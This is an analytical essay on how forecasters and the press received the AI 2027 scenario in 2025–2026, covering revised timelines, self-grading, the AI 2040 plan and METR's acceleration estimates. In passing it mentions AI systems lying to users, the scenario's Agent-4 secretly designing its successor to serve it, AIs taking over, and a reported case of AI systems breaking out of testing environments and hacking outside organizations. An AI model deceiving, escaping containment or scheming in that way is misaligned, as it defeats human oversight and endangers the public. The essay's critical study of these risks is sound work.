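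He had some reason to be satisfied, since he had argued in May that the future would almost certainly not go as the scenario described, and its lead author now agreed that things were going more slowly. He also wrote that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not come this decade. That follows from a median of 2030 if the decade ends with 2029.

But Marcus also wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". That doesn't follow from Kokotajlo's new date, because a forecaster with a median of 2030 can still see a considerable chance of AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029. At the end of December, Kokotajlo gave a 9 percent chance of things "going crazy" during 2026 and a 6 percent chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. His gut feeling, which he had partly overruled in favor of the model, was that the events of AI 2027 would still happen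 in the same order but take perhaps a year or two longer.

When a forecaster changes a date, it shows that the reasons for the earlier date were weaker than they looked. Whether the event will happen is a separate question, and in November 2025 the start of 2027 was still more than a year away. One of Marcus's good arguments against the scenario was his doubt that AIs would develop drives of their own, but a two-year change in Kokotajlo's median did not strengthen it.

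The Marketing AI Institute, which covers AI for business readers, was more careful. It reported that the authors now expected AGI around 2030, that Lifland still considered 2027 possible, and that some sceptics had "claimed victory".

Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and pseudoscience, cared much less about the date. In *The AI 2027 Scenario*, a 22 January 2026 post on his blog NeuroLogica, he called the story a "sci-fi worst-case scenario" and did not think it likely, but he found its basic elements "all individually plausible". He wrote that companies were already racing each other, governments were letting them, and some AI programs were already lying to their users. He thought nobody could say what an AI smarter than people would do, which he saw as part of the danger.

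Novella had noticed that other experts mostly attacked the timeline, and he called this "a small criticism". He invited readers to add twenty years to the scenario and ask whether they felt much better. His question is a good answer to anyone who thought the new dates refuted the scenario. Readers can also worry even if they think the plot is unlikely, because other combinations of the same steps could end just as badly.

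The committee in AI 2027 has to decide in a hurry, before anyone knows how to make a system like Agent-4 safe. With twenty more years, researchers might solve that problem, or governments might agree on rules before anyone had to vote. Novella partly conceded this when he wrote that people need time to prepare. He suggested three laws that would forbid AI to deceive people, conceal information or cause people harm. He admitted that the laws would need far more technical detail, and that it would be hard to predict how an AI would interpret them.

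His summary of the plot wrongly says that China steals Agent-1, rather than Agent-2, and that humanity dies by the "mid 2030s", a mistake Zuckerman had also made. Neither error affects his argument, which would hold for almost any date.

### How the authors graded themselves

On 12 February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

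OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its value grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. But its revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast.

Other results were just as mixed. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. Respondents to a wider forecasting survey also guessed too high, expecting 88 percent by the end of the year when the result was 81. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses that survey and advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of such misses. The AI Futures Project helped with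 that analysis, so it is not fully independent.

Averaged by category, the scores were between 58 and 66 percent, which Lifland and Kokotajlo summarized as roughly 65 percent of the forecast pace. They judged that most predictions without numbers were on schedule. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75 percent.

One can convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's time spans by that pace. In AI 2027, AI is about to take over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication, and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the first span becomes 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months.

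| Pace compared with AI 2027 | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the dates based on the 65 percent figure were slightly too early, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Adjusting for this gave them mid-2028 for the automation of coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence. The coding date was earlier than Kokotajlo's own median at the time. The authors' comparison with reality gave a date only a year or two later than the scenario's, a month after newspapers had said the authors were retreating to 2034.

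The grade is less exact than a single percentage suggests. When the authors averaged individual predictions instead of categories, they got 75 percent, and the median prediction scored 84 percent. They considered both figures less reliable than the lower one they led with. The result also depended on which forecast was used for comparison. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that the team had shown the public. Progress would therefore seem well behind to someone who had followed the public chart, but on schedule to someone who had run the code.

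The weakest measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, which is awkward because that speedup drives the whole second half of the plot. In the comments on an assessment by Second Thoughts, an author of the scenario explained that this measure had scored 17 percent mostly because the team had changed its mind about the starting point. When the team wrote AI 2027, METR had not yet published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. AI Futures Project admitted that its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high, and that its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of the year. The team still had "lots of uncertainty" about the size of the effect.

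In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the method. They had also dropped some old predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow, so part of the rise to 75 percent may come from a change in what they were grading. They reported that their largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, and they called the scenario's chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss.

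Lifland and Kokotajlo had written the predictions, chosen which to count and graded them. They published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction so others could check the grading, but few outsiders seem to have graded the full set themselves. The discussion at Second Thoughts drew on the authors' scores. An independent blogger had made an earlier attempt in the autumn of 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* declared the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and reality only about one month behind. The scenario was only about three months old by then, and three months of events that take four months to happen are moving at 75 percent of the expected pace, which is not far above 65 percent.

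Even a perfect grade for 2025 would not have told anyone much about the scenario's 2027, when AIs take over the research.

### The change in April

The April update reversed more than half of the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast. His median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his median for AGI was now only about a year later than it had been when AI 2027 came out. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave the post the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In the December article that set off the headlines, Kokotajlo had already mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates, and said he planned to revisit his forecast within about three months.

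This time the forecast changed mostly because of new evidence. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, and the results continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder, from completing three-year tasks 80 percent of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate. That second change is a matter of judgment, and a sceptic could fairly object to relaxing the requirement because a model was impressive. But the authors also had evidence from outside the tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

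The April change seems to have drawn no run of headlines comparable to January's, though it would have made a better news story about AI, since it was about what AI systems had done rather than mistakes in a forecaster's equations. The authors did little to attract coverage, publishing a short post called "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" with no new website. January had also offered a simpler story, in which a prophet of doom backs down. It is harder to write a headline about a forecaster who makes a date a few years later and then one and a half years earlier, though such revisions should be expected from someone who keeps checking the evidence.

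As a result, the January figure was still being reported after the forecast it came from had been superseded. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on the website Auton AI News, that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had been 2028 at the launch and December 2030 in January, and 2034 was a date for superintelligence produced with Lifland's settings. Voss dated the change to January but presented it as news, and supported it with a survey from March 2025 and a remark from 2024. Four weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

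## The scenario in the press as AI progress sped up, May to December 2026

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed AI 2027 with a second long scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, which describes what its authors think governments should do. Journalists introduced it as the sequel to a famous prediction. By November, when Lifland and colleagues published their forecast, people were debating that prediction again, because new evidence suggested that AI was speeding up AI research sooner than AI 2027 had forecast.

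### A plan instead of a prediction

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called their new scenario, *AI 2040*, a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's website for the scenario, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase is adapted from nuclear deterrence and presumably means that each side could destroy the other's data centers. Even with the slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans do paid work.

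Kokotajlo told Frazier on a Lawfare podcast in August that 2030, the date for superintelligence without a slowdown, was Larsen's median and that he himself expected it sooner. The team wanted a different year for the next scenario because it had already written one set in 2027. Someone who saw only the two titles could easily think the authors had postponed superintelligence by another 13 years.

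Axios saw the plan before publication, as Roose had seen AI 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) is a brief news report that quotes Kokotajlo and Larsen but no outside expert. It mentions that Vance had read AI 2027, summarizes the proposed deal, and lists the obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and an administration that had only just come around to AI safety. Kokotajlo answered that it is still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

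A columnist for the news site Semafor viewed the plan's economics more favorably than its politics. The columnist called the plan "far from anti-AI propaganda", but thought it read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed for the sake of humanity. Critics who called AI 2027 science fiction in 2025 had found its disaster improbable, but this columnist doubted that leaders would cooperate.

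Kokotajlo told Frazier that the scenario deliberately assumes the government does what the team recommends. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, called it "a crazy thing to try releasing" but relayed Kokotajlo's defense that it is meant as a minimum standard. On this view, when a politician proposes banning data centers or retraining workers, voters can ask whether the politician knows where things will end up, and whether that outcome is at least as good as Plan A.

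Detail is also more useful in a plan than in a forecast, because it gives critics more chances to find a flaw. Kokotajlo had already found one. Almost nothing important happens in AI 2040 until the deal with China, and he now thought that serious domestic regulation should come first, because it might be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. A reader who commented on the launch post noticed that the American government never considers taking over the AI companies, and argued that politicians who came to believe in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. These criticisms are more useful than the comparison with a fairy tale because the authors can revise the plan to address them.

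The Semafor columnist also wondered whether hope would sell AI safety better than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis and that the team would probably "tick off a lot of people due to clumsy framing". The column described AI 2027 only as a prediction that humanity "doesn't make it", leaving out the slowdown ending. But the team had become gloomier about that ending. The AI 2040 website describes AI 2027 as predicting "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", and the second phrase must refer to the slowdown, which the team had originally meant as the hopeful branch.

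Plan A probably drew less attention than AI 2027 had, though the evidence is thin. On the team's newsletter, the post announcing Plan A had about 200 likes after four months, while the November forecast had 209 within a day. Those likes measure interest among people who already followed the team, not among the public. Interviewers also used AI 2027 to explain why people should care about Plan A. 80,000 Hours titled its long interview with Kokotajlo *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

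News outlets still readily published warnings of disaster. In September, Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the AI industry thought AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". A Tallahassee television station's website carried the Scripps News report. Plan A is harder to put in a headline because it describes a verified treaty and gives no date for a disaster.

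### The forecasts of 2025, scored

In October Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which made the most popular film about AI 2027, so he was not a neutral judge. But he included his own forecasts and found that about half had predicted progress that was too slow. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

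| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Task length at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
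| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Large effects on economic output and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

Todd called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, because events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. That range comes from the scenario's authors, who had put the pace at 65 percent in February, so Todd's verdict is not independent. Outsiders can more easily check the revenue forecast, which was too low.

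By this standard, many dismissals from 2025 have proved less accurate than the scenario. Todd's clearest example comes from mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had used similar language about AI 2027.

The last row of the table supports a different group of sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI would change the economy slowly however fast its abilities grew, as Todd had also expected, and so far it has. AI 2027 is harder to score on this point because most of its economic upheaval comes after the end of 2026. None of Todd's measures covers whether AIs develop goals of their own, which was one of Marcus's doubts about the takeover.

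### What set off the November forecasts

The autumn argument began on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had looked inside the company to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in his newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.

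METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues used to calculate that the real world was five months ahead of AI 2027. In their February grading, AI's contribution to research had been the scenario's worst result, at 17 percent of the expected pace. Since the measure went from far behind to well ahead in nine months, it is either changing very fast or very hard to estimate, and probably both.

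Outsiders couldn't check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

The estimate was also unlikely under the AI Futures Project's own model. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model rather than the estimate, though they could not confidently identify where it had failed. They then used several other methods to forecast the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher.

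| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
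| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming AI can drive an intelligence explosion through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the team's model that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

Several of these methods depend on Anthropic's figures or on METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR's estimate is too high, the methods that use it will all give dates that are too early.

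All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance of one before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, because the team had decided in August to forecast only that case. This makes the forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, but harder to score if development is deliberately slowed.

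Lifland and colleagues titled the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In January they had complained, with good reason, that some newspapers made their forecasts sound too certain. But this title leaves out both the probability and the assumption about a slowdown, and a reporter in a hurry could understandably copy it.

### Who moved and who did not

On 19 November Defense One, a news site about the American military, published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton 2026), whose headline continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". This headline is more careful than most of the January ones. "May" and "as soon as" fit a forecast of 35 to 65 percent, and the headline is about what AI might be able to do, not the date of humanity's death.

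Forecasters and researchers mostly announced their new views in newsletters, talks and podcasts, not in newspaper columns. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks and was interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thought AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz agreed that forecast dates should move earlier but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal case. He also thought many of them were only catching up, since AI companies had been describing their faster research for months.

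| Forecaster, November 2026 | Milestone | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Likely, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project authors | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | Before 2028 | 35 to 65%, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | During 2027 | Slightly over 50% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion leading to AI beyond any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
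| Erdil | Intelligence explosion leading to AI beyond any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Expects it; no figure |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within 6 to 12 months | Possible; no figure |
| Tadepalli | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | By the end of 2027 | Unlikely; no figure |

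Ajeya Cotra had made a similar admission in March. In January she had predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November METR, where Cotra works, put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but her January forecast now looks more accurate than she thought in March.

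Karthik Tadepalli, by contrast, grew less comfortable with METR's report on Anthropic after writing an explainer that largely supported it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually think the difficult part comes afterward, when AI needs data about the world outside AI companies. METR's report contains no evidence about that part, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. This is his best argument, and it applies directly to AI 2027, where the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes four months.

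He also doubted that AI had caused most of the speed-up. If Anthropic had been increasing the computing power for its experiments at twice the usual rate, that alone could have made progress about 1.24 times as fast. He thought some increase very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power. But AI would then be partly responsible for the extra computing power, so the two explanations are harder to separate than he suggested.

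Tadepalli was most sceptical of what Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls, where the claimed speed-up reached 12 times in October. He calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best AI models, which he found hard to believe. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues, or 30 percent of their team's computing power. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that AI made each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast. However, OpenAI had asked them to compare its newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with having no AI. The true speed-up must therefore be larger than 1.3, as Tadepalli also expected, though it could still be far below seven.

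### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR published its regular update on time horizons on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The report came out ten days after the AI Futures Project's new forecast, so it can't have prompted the forecast, but its finding was consistent with it.

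This number matches the faster curve in AI 2027's supplement, on which doublings keep getting shorter and would have averaged about 3.6 months between March 2025 and November 2026. The exact match is partly luck, because METR measured 50 percent success on new tasks, while the supplement used 80 percent success on older ones. The match also doesn't settle titotal's objection, because a steady doubling every 3.6 months would give the same average and would separate sharply from the supplement's curve only during 2027.

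MIT Technology Review concentrated on what the models still did badly, as summarized in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A computer can quickly check an answer in coding or math, but not the choice of a research direction.

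Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and told the magazine he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. That shortfall is a problem for a forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027, because such researchers would have to design experiments as well as run them. However, the AI Futures Project's August update cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments, although those tasks also had checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models may therefore design some useful tests next year even if they design none this year, but the 3.6-month doubling can't be used to predict when.

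### Erdil and Kokotajlo

A week later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both thought the world needed a sensible plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it might need a treaty.

They disagreed most about whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. In this feedback loop, AIs would use a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data ever more efficiently, and ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to make this likely and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Patel's written summary rounds this to about 20 percent before 2029 and puts Kokotajlo's estimate at more than 50 percent.

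Kokotajlo argued that once AI research is fully automated, progress will probably accelerate a lot, and that present weaknesses will then disappear quickly, such as AI's need for far more data than a person to learn the same thing. Erdil and Tadepalli both doubted that the loop of AI speeding up AI research would get that far. METR's reports can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has yet fully automated AI research.

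Erdil, the more sceptical guest on Patel's podcast, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, but he also saw a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years. A newspaper that reported only the median would leave that out. His forecast also implies a serious chance that Marcus would be wrong. Marcus wrote in November 2025 that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

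Patel opened by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably not all be dead in a couple of years, but that unless AI companies slowed down substantially, humans would probably lose control to misaligned AIs. Patel had turned a conditional warning about loss of control into a prediction of extinction. He knew Kokotajlo's work well and had interviewed him at length before, so it is not surprising that headline writers made the same mistake.

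Faster progress makes only part of that claim more likely, since a takeover also depends on the AIs' goals and on how much power they gain. A sceptic might have given a 20 percent chance each to AI research being fully automated, to the AIs having goals that favoured a takeover, and to their gaining enough power to carry it out. The chance of all three would then be 0.8 percent. If the news of November persuaded the sceptic to raise the chance of automation to 60 percent, the chance of all three would still be only 2.4 percent. It could rise further if rapid progress left researchers less time to correct an AI's goals, but that is a separate argument, and a time horizon doesn't measure that effect.

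Erdil and Kokotajlo did discuss the other steps. They disagreed about how well AIs would treat people once they vastly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. On the Lawfare podcast in August, Frazier had mentioned to Kokotajlo that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments and hacked outside organizations. Such incidents are more relevant to a takeover than any measure of coding skill, because the AIs did things their developers did not intend. But they fall far short of what Agent-4 does in AI 2027, where it secretly designs its successor to serve it.
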